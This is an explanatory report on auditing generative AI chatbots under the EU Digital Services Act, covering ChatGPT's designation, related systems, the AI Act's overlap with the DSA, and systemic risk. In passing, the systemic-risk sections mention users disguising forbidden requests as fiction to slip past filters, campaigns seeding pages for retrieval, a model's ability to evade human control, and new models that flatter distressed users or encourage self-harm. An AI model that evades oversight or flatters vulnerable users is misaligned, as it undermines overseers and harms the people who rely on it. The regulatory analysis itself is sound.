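# Auditing generative AI under the EU Digital Services Act: what can be tested and how

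## What the Digital Services Act requires, and what a chatbot consists of

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a European Union law that governs how online services, such as social networks, marketplaces, search engines and web hosts, deal with illegal content and what they must tell their users. The largest services must also look for wider harms to society, reduce them, and pay an outside firm to check their compliance every year. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's database of legislation, lists the Act as Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, signed on 19 October 2022 and in force. In August 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in the group of largest services, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

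### The tiers of duties

Article 2 of the *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2022) limits the law to intermediary services, and Article 3 names three kinds. A "mere conduit" carries data across a network or gives access to one. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery. A hosting service stores information that its users supply. Every intermediary has a few basic duties, and the list grows with the role and size of the service.

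| Tier | What belongs in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary service | Internet access providers, caching services and all the services below | A contact point, clear terms of use, a yearly report on content moderation |
| Hosting service | Services that store users' information, such as cloud storage | A channel for reporting illegal content, reasons to the user for each removal |
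| Online platform | Hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, such as social networks | A complaints system, labelled advertising, an account of how recommendations work, protection of minors |
| Designated service | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them | Risk assessment, mitigation, a yearly independent audit, data access for researchers |

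Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, draw the Act's duties as a pyramid, with the universal ones at the base. Search engines do not fit neatly into it. The Act defines them as intermediary services that let users search, in principle, all websites, but it addresses the duties in the two middle rows to hosting services and online platforms by name. A search engine that is neither of these therefore has the duties at the base and, if it is large enough, those at the top.

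The Act also exempts hosts from liability for illegal content stored by users, provided the host does not know about the content or removes it quickly after finding out. Authorities may not require intermediaries to monitor everything that passes through their services.

The threshold of 45 million is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission has to adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more. Providers count their own users and, at least every six months, must publish an average for the previous six. Platform providers count anyone who has seen content the platform hosts, while search engine providers count anyone who has entered a query and seen indexed results. The counting method can determine whether a service reaches the threshold. In the European Commission's (2026) list of designated services, the fashion retailer Zalando has 74.5 million monthly users for its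 own retail business but only 26.8 million for third-party content. A service leaves the top tier if it stays below the threshold for a full year, as the adult site Stripchat did in 2025.

The Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026, bringing the number of designated services to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The strictest duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider. For these three services, that means January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

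### Who enforces the Act

Most services are supervised by the member state where they have their main establishment, and a national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator leads that work. For designated services, the Commission alone enforces the top-tier duties and can also enforce the lower ones. In ChatGPT's case, it will work with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (Law Society Gazette, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, 2026). The Commission can demand data, inspect premises and require a provider to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them.

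The Commission can fine a designated service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, which is up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. It can separately fine a company up to 1% of turnover for giving misleading answers to its questions, and can add daily penalties if a company ignores a decision.

By late July 2026 the Commission had imposed three fines for breaches of the Act. The first, in December 2025, was €120 million against the social network X. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists a deceptive paid "blue checkmark" and an inadequate advertising archive among the grounds. The Commission then fined two marketplaces, Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million in July 2026. AliExpress has reportedly said it will appeal.

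The two marketplace cases matter more for audits because they focused on the quality of risk assessments. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes that platforms need "robust evidence and meaningful metrics" to show they have assessed their risks properly. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu has since had to promise a risk analysis tailored to its own platform, with "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures work. None of the three fines concerned text written by a company's own AI model.

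### One yearly cycle

The cycle begins with the risk assessment, which the provider writes itself. The provider must identify and analyse the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. Article 34 lists the kinds of harm that count as systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, fundamental rights or health. The assessment must also cover systems related to the service, such as its algorithms. The first assessment is due on the day the duties begin and the next within a year. The provider must also assess the risks before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on them.

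Article 35 then requires the provider to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to mitigate the risks found. The article lists options the provider can choose from, such as redesigning a feature, changing the terms of use, testing and adapting an algorithm, or putting more staff on moderation.

An independent firm then audits the result at least once a year, at the provider's expense. The firm must not have sold the provider other services on the same matters in the previous twelve months, may not audit the same provider for more than ten consecutive years, and may not charge a fee that depends on its findings. The provider must give the auditors access to its data and premises and answer their questions. The auditors examine compliance with all the Act's due diligence duties, including basic ones such as having a contact point, and give an opinion of "positive", "positive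 with comments" or "negative". They add recommendations unless the opinion is "positive".

The provider has one month to reply with an audit implementation report explaining what it will do about each recommendation. If it declines to follow one, it must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken to fix the breach.

Finally, the provider must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, together with the results of the risk assessment, the mitigation measures and its reply to the audit. It may cut confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public versions, but must give the Commission and the national coordinator the full text and the reasons for the cuts.

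This order means a long wait for outsiders. The Commission designated YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in April 2023. The earliest audit reports on these platforms that Solarova and colleagues examined came out in the last quarter of 2024. If OpenAI's first audit takes a full year from January 2027, outsiders may not read ChatGPT's first risk assessment until spring 2028. By then OpenAI may well have replaced the model that the assessment describes.

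### How a language model produces an answer

A chatbot is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of one. To write an answer, software runs the function, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until it picks a token that marks the end.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust billions of numbers inside the function so that it predicts text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents. They then adjust it further with examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it, and declines some requests. The finished model contains nothing like a list of approved answers, so someone has to run it to find out what it will write about an election. It also contains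 no reliable record of which document a statement came from.

Even then, one run may not settle the matter, because the software usually picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the next token in a sentence about a voting deadline can only be one of three months, whose scores are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are 87%, 12% and just under 2%. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, but the others can still appear.

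The small chance of picking a less likely token at each step adds up over a whole answer. If the most likely token has a 95% chance at each of 100 steps, the chance of picking it every time is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. So the same prompt will rarely give the same wording twice. Most of the variation is harmless, such as "however" in place of "but", though a different month for the deadline would change the answer's meaning.

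Developers can set the temperature so low that the software always picks the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Even then, rounding differences on busy servers can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. A chatbot's ordinary interface usually doesn't offer this setting.

This conflicts with the way audit firms normally work. As Solarova and colleagues point out, the firms' techniques come from financial reporting and IT controls, where a control that works today will work tomorrow unless somebody changes it. The researchers' evidence concerns recommendation and advertising systems on social media, not chatbots, but a chatbot is, if anything, harder to audit because it can answer the same question differently a minute later.

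### One question on its way through the product

The public uses chatbots, which are products built around a model, and the other parts can matter as much as the model. For example, a Portuguese citizen living in Belgium might ask, "Can I still register to vote by post in next month's election?" Products differ in their parts and in the order of the steps, but a typical sequence is as follows.

Two people who type the same words can send the model quite different texts, because the chatbot may add other information. The interface, meaning the app or website, can add the date, the language and a rough location. If it adds "Belgium", the model may well answer about Belgian rules even if the user means an election in Portugal. Many chatbots also have a memory, which keeps notes from earlier conversations and inserts them into new ones. A note that the user is Portuguese would help here, but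 a note about the party she supports could change an answer that should be the same for every voter.

Next, a safety filter, usually a separate, smaller model, may classify the message as permitted or problematic. If the provider has set it to catch questions about voting, the user gets a fixed message pointing her to the electoral authority, and the main model does not run.

The software places instructions in front of the user's question. The provider writes these instructions, and users normally do not see them. They might require the model to stay neutral between parties or to search the web for anything recent. The provider can rewrite them in an afternoon without retraining the model, and this may change the answers to thousands of election questions.

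Web search is important for this question because next month's deadline probably falls after the model's training data ends. When the model's output calls for a search, the software sends a query to a search index and puts extracts from some of the results into the model's input. The model, not the user, writes this query and may name the wrong country. The index may also rank a campaign site or a page from the last election above the official page. If no search takes place, the model can still produce a deadline from patterns in older texts, which may be wrong but will read as fluently as a correct one.

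The model then writes its reply, with the randomness described above. It can misstate a page even when the search found the right one. A second filter may check the finished text and block it. Finally, the interface determines what appears on the screen, such as links to sources beside the claims or a warning to check the date.

So when a chatbot gives a wrong deadline, the error can have half a dozen causes, each with its own remedy, and an auditor can seldom identify the cause from the answer alone. An auditor who examined only the model would miss most of these causes.

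### Rules written for other people's content

The Digital Services Act fits chatbots awkwardly because it is built around information that someone other than the service supplies. Under the Act, a host stores information "provided by" a user, and content moderation means acting against that information. Search engines in 2022 ranked pages that other people had written. A chatbot may draw on such pages, but it writes the answer itself.

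Someone who reports illegal content to a hosting service has to give its exact electronic location, such as a web address. An answer in a private chat normally has no public address, and the next person to ask may get a different answer. A platform can take down a post and a chatbot provider can withhold an answer, but to stop the same claim from coming back, the provider has to change the model or one of the parts around it and then test whether the change worked.

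Some of the Act's wording is broad enough that it could cover chatbots. The definition of a search engine allows for results "in any format", and Article 34 covers risks from a service's design and algorithms regardless of who wrote the harmful text. The top-tier duties to assess and reduce risk therefore suit a chatbot better than the middle-tier notice-and-removal duties.

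## Which generative AI services and functions the Act covers

These duties apply to a chatbot only if the product, or some part of it, meets one of the definitions in Article 3, however many people use it. Lawyers disagreed for three years about whether ChatGPT meets one, and the Commission's designation settled only part of that disagreement.

### ChatGPT against three definitions

Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries "to perform searches of, in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language. The query can be on any subject and can be a keyword, a spoken request, a phrase "or other input". The service must return results, in any format, in which users can find information related to their request.

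When ChatGPT searches the web, it easily meets most of the Act's definition of an online search engine. The user asks a question on any subject, and the software fetches pages and returns an answer with links. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform* (Internet Policy Review), argue that the words "in principle" in the definition leave room for gaps in coverage. Some publishers keep their sites out of ChatGPT's search, but Google also indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. They also point out that the definition prescribes no format for results, so it allows a written summary as well as the traditional list of links. Google and Bing now also show AI summaries.

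A model without web search fits the Act's definition of an online search engine much less well, because it writes from patterns it learned in training and visits no websites. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that such a model does the same job for the user as a search engine. They cite Hernandez and colleagues (2024), who found that for many facts, a simple linear formula applied to a model's internal state approximates how the model retrieves the fact. This is decent evidence that models store facts in a form they can retrieve. But Article 3(j) requires searches of websites, and an encyclopaedia on a CD-ROM also answers questions without being a search engine.

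It is also unclear whether even ordinary search engines count as an "intermediary service", because they do not obviously fit any of the three kinds the Act names (mere conduit, caching and hosting). Joan Barata, a visiting law professor at Católica University in Porto, raised this objection about ChatGPT in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025). He added that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in the strict sense.

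Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosting services. A hosting service stores information "provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service". On their reading, someone who types a query implicitly asks the search engine to store it, because search histories and personalised results depend on stored queries. They apply the same reasoning to prompts, since ChatGPT keeps conversations so that users can return to them.

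Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in 2023 that the hosting definition does not cover large generative models. Lorente and Gardhouse quote their argument that users request information from such a model but "can hardly be said to provide this information", because the model produces the text. Hacker, Engel and Mauer rely on a 2011 case about eBay, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can lose its status as a host if it gives up its neutral position, for example by promoting its users' offers. A company whose model writes the text interferes far more than one that promotes its users' offers.

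Lorente and Gardhouse concede this for the answers and defend the hosting label only for what users put in. The concession is large because most of the harm an auditor would look for is in the answers. The storage argument may also be too broad, since banks and airlines store what their customers type too, and nobody calls them hosting services for that reason.

Article 3(i) defines an online platform as a hosting service that, at a user's request, "stores and disseminates information to the public". "The public" means a potentially unlimited number of people, so private chats do not qualify. Lorente and Gardhouse think that chats shared through a link do not qualify either, because ChatGPT has no public directory of them.

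Custom GPTs come closer to meeting the Act's definition of an online platform. These are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and documents and can publish for any registered user to find. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that they meet the definition, but quote it without its exception. Article 3(i) excludes an activity that is "a minor and purely ancillary feature of another service" and that for technical reasons cannot work without that service, unless the provider combined the two to get around the Act. OpenAI could argue that custom GPTs are such a feature. There are no public figures for their use in the EU, so outsiders can't easily judge how minor they are.

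### The designation of 31 August 2026

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, recall that they argued for the search engine label in a 2023 paper, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access and well before the Commission adopted the label. They also note that OpenAI's transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024.

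OpenAI launched the current search function in October 2024. It reported that the function averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, and 159.1 million over the six months to March 2026. The second figure is about three and a half times the threshold. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that while the Commission was considering the matter, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked it whether search and conversation were one service or two.

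Both figures leave out people who use ChatGPT only for conversation. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, because the software itself determines when to search. They say at least 46% of prompts lead to a search, but they cite a Forbes article whose title is about company culture, so the number needs better support. The choice of which users to count made no difference for ChatGPT, which passed the threshold on search users alone. It could determine whether a chatbot passes if it has 60 million users in the EU but only 30 million of them receive answers that draw on a search.

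The Commission's published reasoning is very short. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, the Commission described ChatGPT as an AI system that can respond to users' prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concluded that it is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The Act has no category called "hybrid service". The phrase describes a product that both converses and searches, but leaves unclear whether the duties apply to the whole product or only to its search function. The full decision might settle this, but the Commission had not published it by 3 September, as the media lawyer Tobias Mast pointed out in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026).

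The new duties begin in January 2027, as the European Commission announced. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) incorrectly gives the end of November. OpenAI must complete a yearly cycle of risk assessment, mitigation and audit, keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows, and set up a compliance function separate from the rest of its operations. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) lists further duties, including publishing content moderation reports twice a year and giving internal data to researchers approved by a regulator under Article 40.

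The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules for audits. According to the news site IEU Monitoring, the services that the Commission designated in April 2023 had at most 16 months until their first audit, which set the deadline at the end of August 2024. The 16 months are made up of the four months before the duties began plus one year. By the same count, ChatGPT's first audit would be due by the end of December 2027, or the first days of January 2028 if the notification reached OpenAI a little after the announcement.

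The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine settled that an answer written by a language model can count as a search result, and that a product can be a search engine even if it does many other things. The Act therefore covers at least one generative AI product. Hacker, Engel and Mauer may still be right about hosting, because the Commission used the search engine definition and has not said publicly that ChatGPT is a host. It also has not said whether custom GPTs make ChatGPT a platform.

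Even after the designation, the Act is difficult to apply to text that the provider's own model writes. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University observes that the Act's idea of an intermediary assumes a provider that is neutral towards content and has no editorial responsibility for it. He thinks the words "in any format" give the Commission a reasonable argument, though generative AI had a much smaller role when legislators wrote them in 2022. Olaizola Rosenblat reports that OpenAI did not contest the Commission's description. Amazon and Zalando, by contrast, challenged their designations in the EU courts.

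Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, sees another reason for the choice of label. She argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI the liability protection that companies have for content their users upload. This seems overstated, because the exemption for hosts covers information that users provide and would probably not have covered text the model generates under either label.

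### Answers given without a web search

The designation determines how much of ChatGPT the first audit has to examine. According to a Politico report cited by Stan, it may exclude most conversation. The Act should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when she then talks with it about whom to vote for.

Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way to bring the conversation in. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine. They make the suggestion in a sentence, but one can spell out the steps:

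1. The Commission has designated ChatGPT, so Article 34 applies to it.
2. Article 34(1) obliges OpenAI to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems".
3. A related system need not be a search engine or a platform in its own right.
4. The function that answers without searching has a close enough connection with the search function to count as related.
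5. OpenAI must therefore assess the risks of answers given without a search.

The first two steps come directly from the designation and the Act. The third is hard to deny because, although the Act does not define "related system", Article 34 requires providers to consider their advertising systems and recommendation algorithms, and neither is an intermediary service by itself. Nearly all the disagreement is about the fourth step.

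The best evidence for this is that ChatGPT decides when a question calls for the live web, so users no longer have to select a search mode, as Olaizola Rosenblat explains. A decision not to search is therefore part of how the search function operates. If a voter asks about a registration deadline and ChatGPT answers from its training data with last year's date, the fault may lie in the decision to skip the search. An assessment that left out such answers would examine the search engine only when it searched.

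A conversation also does not divide neatly into searched and unsearched parts. If ChatGPT looks up the parties' programmes in its second reply, the extracts can stay in the model's input for the third and fourth, which may draw on them without a new search. An auditor who wanted to leave out "pure" conversation would need a rule for such replies, and the Commission has not published one.

The connection with search is weaker when a user asks for a poem or talks about her loneliness. These uses may share only a model and a screen with search. A strict reader of Article 34 could accept the fourth step for questions of fact but reject it for these uses.

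The obvious objection comes from Snapchat's designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service, although users reach both through one app. If sharing an app and an account were enough to make a system "related", the risk assessment would also have to cover Snapchat's private messages, and limiting the designation to the social network would achieve little. On this view, ChatGPT's conversations are the counterpart of Snapchat's messages.

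There are two replies to this. First, the Snapchat case concerns which service the Commission designated, whereas Article 34 covers what the provider of a designated service must examine, so a function outside the designation can still be a related system. Second, Snapchat's social network does not produce the messages people send each other, whereas ChatGPT uses the same model to write answers with and without search, so a change to the model's training can affect both. The second reply seems stronger, but it depends on what makes two systems related, which the Commission has not explained.

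Two further details favour a broad reading, though neither proves it. The Law Society Gazette reports that the designation allows the Commission to assess the functionalities behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system", which at least shows that the Commission has considered related systems. The Commission's announcement also lists users' mental well-being among the risks to assess, and in a chatbot that risk probably comes more from long conversations than from web searches. But the same announcement covered Reddit and Roblox, so the list was not written for ChatGPT alone.

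If the "related system" argument fails, Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI would still have to examine the model, because its design, from its training data to the way it ranks sources, also affects answers that use web search. This argument is safer but covers less. It would cover a model that favours one party when it summarises news pages, but would not clearly cover the same model encouraging a distressed user who never asked for anything from the web.

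OpenAI will make the first choice between these readings when it writes its risk assessment.

### Assistants inside other services, and Gemini

The Act applies more clearly to an assistant built into a designated service. The Commission told Jahangir in October 2025 that a large language model could come under the Act if a company integrated it into a designated service. The Commission designated Bing and Google Search in April 2023. Copilot in Bing and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places among its search results, are therefore parts of services that already have to assess their risks. They need no designation of their own, because Article 34 covers the design and functioning of a service and its related systems.

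The Commission has acted on this view. In May 2024 it sent Microsoft a binding request for information about the risks of generative AI in Bing, including Copilot. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, working on the same assumption, is using the Act's rules on data access to study whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. Lorente and Gardhouse leave open how their hybrid category would apply to such built-in functions. But an AI Overview appears inside a search engine, so whether it is one itself hardly matters for the risk assessment.

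Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, published before the decision, makes the same distinction between built-in and separate assistants. It likens ChatGPT to a search engine and adds that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, "as Grok is". Grok is built into X, which has been a designated service since April 2023.

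Google also offers its chatbot, Gemini, on a separate site and app. ChatGPT was the first chatbot the Commission designated, so the 2023 designation of Google Search did not cover Gemini. The strictest duties could come to apply to Gemini in two ways.

The Commission could designate Gemini in its own right. Gemini can search the web, so the reasoning about ChatGPT applies fairly directly, and the remaining condition is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Someone could also argue that Gemini is a related system of Google Search, but that is harder to defend than the argument about ChatGPT's conversations. People can use Google Search without opening the Gemini site, and the two products have separate screens and conversations. The main link would be a shared model, and if that were enough, every product built on a Gemini model might become a related system of Google Search.

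| Product | Position under the strictest duties | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT when it searches the web | Covered, with duties from January 2027 | Designated as a search engine |
| ChatGPT when it does not search | In dispute | Possibly a related system of the search function |
| Copilot in Bing | Covered | Part of a designated search engine |
| AI Overviews in Google Search | Covered | Part of a designated search engine |
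| Gemini on its own site | Not covered by the designation of Google Search | Would need its own designation, or a convincing link to Google Search |

The result can look arbitrary to a user. The Portuguese voter in Belgium may get her answer from an AI Overview in Google Search or from Gemini. Google's models generate both answers, and both could contain the same mistake. Article 34 requires Google to assess the risk from AI Overviews, but not from Gemini unless the Commission acts. The same question arises for Microsoft's separate Copilot app.

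### The division of work with the AI Act

A second EU law, the AI Act of 2024, applies to AI models and systems whether or not they are part of an intermediary service. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. For the most capable models, they must also evaluate and reduce "systemic risk". The Digital Services Act uses the same term, but in the AI Act it means large-scale harms that come from a model's advanced capabilities, and it has no fixed link to the list in Article 34 of the Digital Services Act.

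The AI Act applies to a model even when it is built into another company's product, while the Digital Services Act covers services that the public uses. If a software firm buys access to an OpenAI model and builds it into an accounting program, the AI Act still applies to OpenAI's model. The Digital Services Act does not require OpenAI to assess the accounting program, because the program is neither a search engine nor a platform.

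Bassini thinks the designation fills a gap, because no other rule required companies to assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the application. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam, similarly told Jahangir that the Digital Services Act widens the inquiry from the risks of the model itself to the ways people may use it, for example to spread illegal content. It also gives researchers a right to data, which the AI Act does not. Barata expected clear overlaps between the two laws' rules on systemic risk.

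The AI Act deals with the overlap in two of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law. Recital 119 says that a chatbot may be used to provide a search engine "to the extent that" it searches, in principle, all websites and works the results into its output. Lorente and Gardhouse cite this in favour of covering ChatGPT under the DSA. The recital strongly supports covering the answers that ChatGPT bases on a web search, but "to the extent that" can also be read as limiting coverage to those answers.

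Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, models are subject to the risk management rules of the Digital Services Act to the extent that they are embedded in a designated service, and the corresponding duties of the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled". This is meant to spare a provider from doing the same risk work twice. The presumption does not apply if significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. A model's ability to evade human control might be an example, since Article 34 of the Digital Services Act does not mention it.

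The presumption has limited force because it appears in a recital of the AI Act and not in any article. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no binding rule alone. The presumption also covers only "corresponding" duties, so OpenAI still has to publish its summary of training material, for which the Digital Services Act has no equivalent. And it applies only to the extent that the model is embedded in the designated service. If OpenAI argued that its designation covers web search alone, it could hardly rely on the presumption for risks that arise in ordinary conversation, and it would have more to show under the AI Act.

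In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus. They would have made the Commission the sole supervisor, under the AI Act, of AI systems that are designated services or parts of them. The proposal's explanatory text called the risk assessment, mitigation and audit under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for examining such systems, while keeping the Commission's power to enforce the AI Act afterwards. As proposed, the amendments would have given the audit of a chatbot more weight than Recital 118 does, although they did not change the recital's wording.

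## Systemic risk when the provider's own model writes the content

Article 34 sorts the harms a provider must assess into four groups, and it applies regardless of who or what wrote the harmful text. Legislators drew up the list with social networks, marketplaces and ordinary search engines in mind, but most of it fits chatbots reasonably well. Illegal content fits less easily, because the Act refers to its "dissemination" and a chatbot usually shows an answer to one person.

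### The four groups of risk

| Group in Article 34(1) | What it includes | A failure a language model could produce |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Illegal content | Its dissemination through the service, for example hate speech, child sexual abuse material or offers of illegal goods | A user asks where to buy a prescription drug, and the answer recommends a shop that sells it illegally |
| (b) Fundamental rights | Negative effects on rights such as dignity, privacy, free expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination and consumer protection | An answer attributes a criminal conviction to a schoolteacher who has none |
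| (c) Public life | Negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security | A list of the candidates for mayor leaves out one of the five |
| (d) Health and safety of people | Negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being | A teenager describes going days without food, and the answer treats it as ordinary dieting |

One answer can fall into more than one group. The false conviction damages the teacher's privacy and may also be illegal defamation. For every group except illegal content, Article 34 expressly covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so a provider must assess these risks even before anyone is harmed.

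Failures like the one in the last row have occurred in a designated search engine. Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews media for children, found that Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode missed signs of suicide risk, treated symptoms of eating disorders as normal and gave instructions for making deepfakes, according to the OECD's *Google Search AI Features Pose Harm to Children, Report Finds* (2026). Users have to click to enter AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google Search, but they cannot switch off either feature, as Common Sense Media's *Google Search* notes. These findings show that the failures occur, but Google would also need to know how often they occur to assess the risk.

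Article 34(2) lists the possible causes of systemic risk that a provider must examine: recommendation algorithms and "any other relevant algorithmic system", content moderation, the terms of use and their enforcement, advertising systems, and the handling of data. In a chatbot, the language model is clearly a relevant algorithmic system, and the chatbot's memory of past conversations is a data practice. A filter that checks users' messages resembles content moderation. The Act defines moderation in terms of what users supply, so a filter on the model's answers does not quite fit, but the provider must still examine it as an algorithmic system.

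The provider must also consider deliberate manipulation. Some users disguise a forbidden request as fiction to get it past a filter, and a political campaign could publish large numbers of web pages for the chatbot to retrieve.

### One bad answer and a systemic risk

Every chatbot will sometimes give a bad answer, and the Act cannot sensibly treat each bad answer as a systemic risk. The Act doesn't define systemic risk beyond its list of harms, which leaves "significant room for interpretation", according to DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*. But Article 34 requires providers to consider the severity and probability of each risk. Recital 79 suggests judging severity by how many people the harm could affect, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to put right.

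The error rate matters because ChatGPT's search function has so many users, 159.1 million a month in the EU according to the latest published figures. If 1% of them each ask one question about voting in the month before an election, and 0.1% of the answers give a wrong deadline, about 1,600 answers will be wrong. If 5% of the answers give a wrong deadline, the number is nearly 80,000.

The distribution of the errors also matters. If 1,600 errors are scattered across the EU, they will hardly affect any result, but the same number among speakers of one language in one city might. Article 34(2) requires providers to consider regional and linguistic aspects, so an average error rate for the EU would not be enough.

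Rare failures can still be systemic if they are severe enough. Someone who misses a voting deadline because of a chatbot's wrong answer loses a vote, but the provider can correct the answer for the next person. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, the harm may be irreversible, so even one such answer in a million conversations could belong in the risk assessment.

MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* argues that the decisive question is whether the provider could foresee the risks and whether it assessed and mitigated them before deploying the system on a large scale, not whether it could have avoided every harmful output. This standard suits language models, whose answers vary at random. A provider cannot guarantee that a particular sentence will never appear, but it can estimate how often a type of failure occurs and show how it responded.

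### Whether an answer to one user is "dissemination"

A private answer arguably falls outside the first group of risks. "Dissemination" normally means spreading, and the Act's definition of "dissemination to the public" in Article 3(k) excludes private chats and covers only information that a user provided. Recital 80 also says that illegal content may pose a significant systemic risk where it can spread rapidly and widely.

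However, Article 34(1)(a) leaves out the words "to the public". Legislators had defined the longer phrase but used the shorter one here, so they may have meant something broader. An ordinary search engine also shows each page of results to one person at a time, and the Act expressly applies Article 34 to search engines. If a chatbot recommends the same illegal pharmacy to ten thousand people who ask similar questions, it has spread the recommendation about as widely as a post with ten thousand views.

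The broader reading seems right for answers that recur, but it is weaker for a text that one user gets from the model after an hour of trying and does not share. If she instead posts the text on a social network, the dissemination takes place there, though the chatbot's provider may still have to consider such posts as a risk from the use of its service.

Only one of the four groups of systemic risk mentions dissemination. Under fundamental rights, OpenAI would therefore have to assess the risk that its model falsely says someone has a criminal conviction, even if only one person ever read each answer. The requirement of dissemination matters most for content that is illegal but has no clear effect on anyone's rights, health or vote.

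### Reducing the risks and marking synthetic media

Article 35(1) lists eleven kinds of measure. For a chatbot, the most obvious is testing and adapting the algorithm, for example by training the model further or rewriting its hidden instructions. Others include changing the interface, strengthening internal supervision, checking users' ages and giving parents controls. The provider must choose measures that suit the specific risk and pay special attention to their effect on fundamental rights. For example, a filter that blocked every question about elections would stop the chatbot from giving voters wrong deadlines, but it would also stop it from giving them correct ones.

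The last item in the list covers generated or manipulated images, recordings and videos that resemble real people, objects, places or events and could pass as authentic. A provider that adopts this measure marks such material prominently and gives users an easy way to flag it. The item does not mention text, so it calls for a label on a fake video of a minister but not on the same words in a written quotation invented by ChatGPT. The AI Act has its own marking rules, which do include text.

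Labels work only against some harms. They can stop a viewer from mistaking a fake video for a real one, but they do little for a woman whose photograph someone has altered to undress her, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows a model made it.

### New features and model updates

A yearly assessment could miss a feature that a provider launches between assessments. Article 34(1) therefore requires a separate assessment before the provider deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact on the risks identified". The provider sends its report on this ad hoc assessment to the Commission and the national coordinator, and publishes it with the other reports at the end of the yearly cycle. The Act defines neither "functionalities" nor "critical impact", so the provider is the first to judge what counts as either.

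Google submitted an ad hoc risk assessment for AI Overviews before it launched them in Europe, according to MLex's *Google’s AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says*. In its next yearly assessment, Google (2025) covered the introduction of AI Overviews in a separate part of the results for Search. Google has therefore accepted that the duty to assess risks can apply to a generative feature.

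It is harder to tell whether a model update counts as new functionality. Suppose OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT in March without changing the interface. OpenAI could argue that it has deployed no new functionality because users can do exactly what they could do in February. On this reading, a new model could never trigger the duty, even though a button for editing photographs could.

That reading would defeat much of the purpose of the duty. A new model can change the answer to every question, and it may flatter distressed users more than the old one did or refuse fewer dangerous requests. It would be better to compare how the old and new models behave on the risks already in the assessment. If the new model encourages self-harm twice as often in the same test conversations, OpenAI should assess the change before launch, even if the interface stays the same. A note in the file should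 be enough for an update that only corrects spelling in Slovenian.

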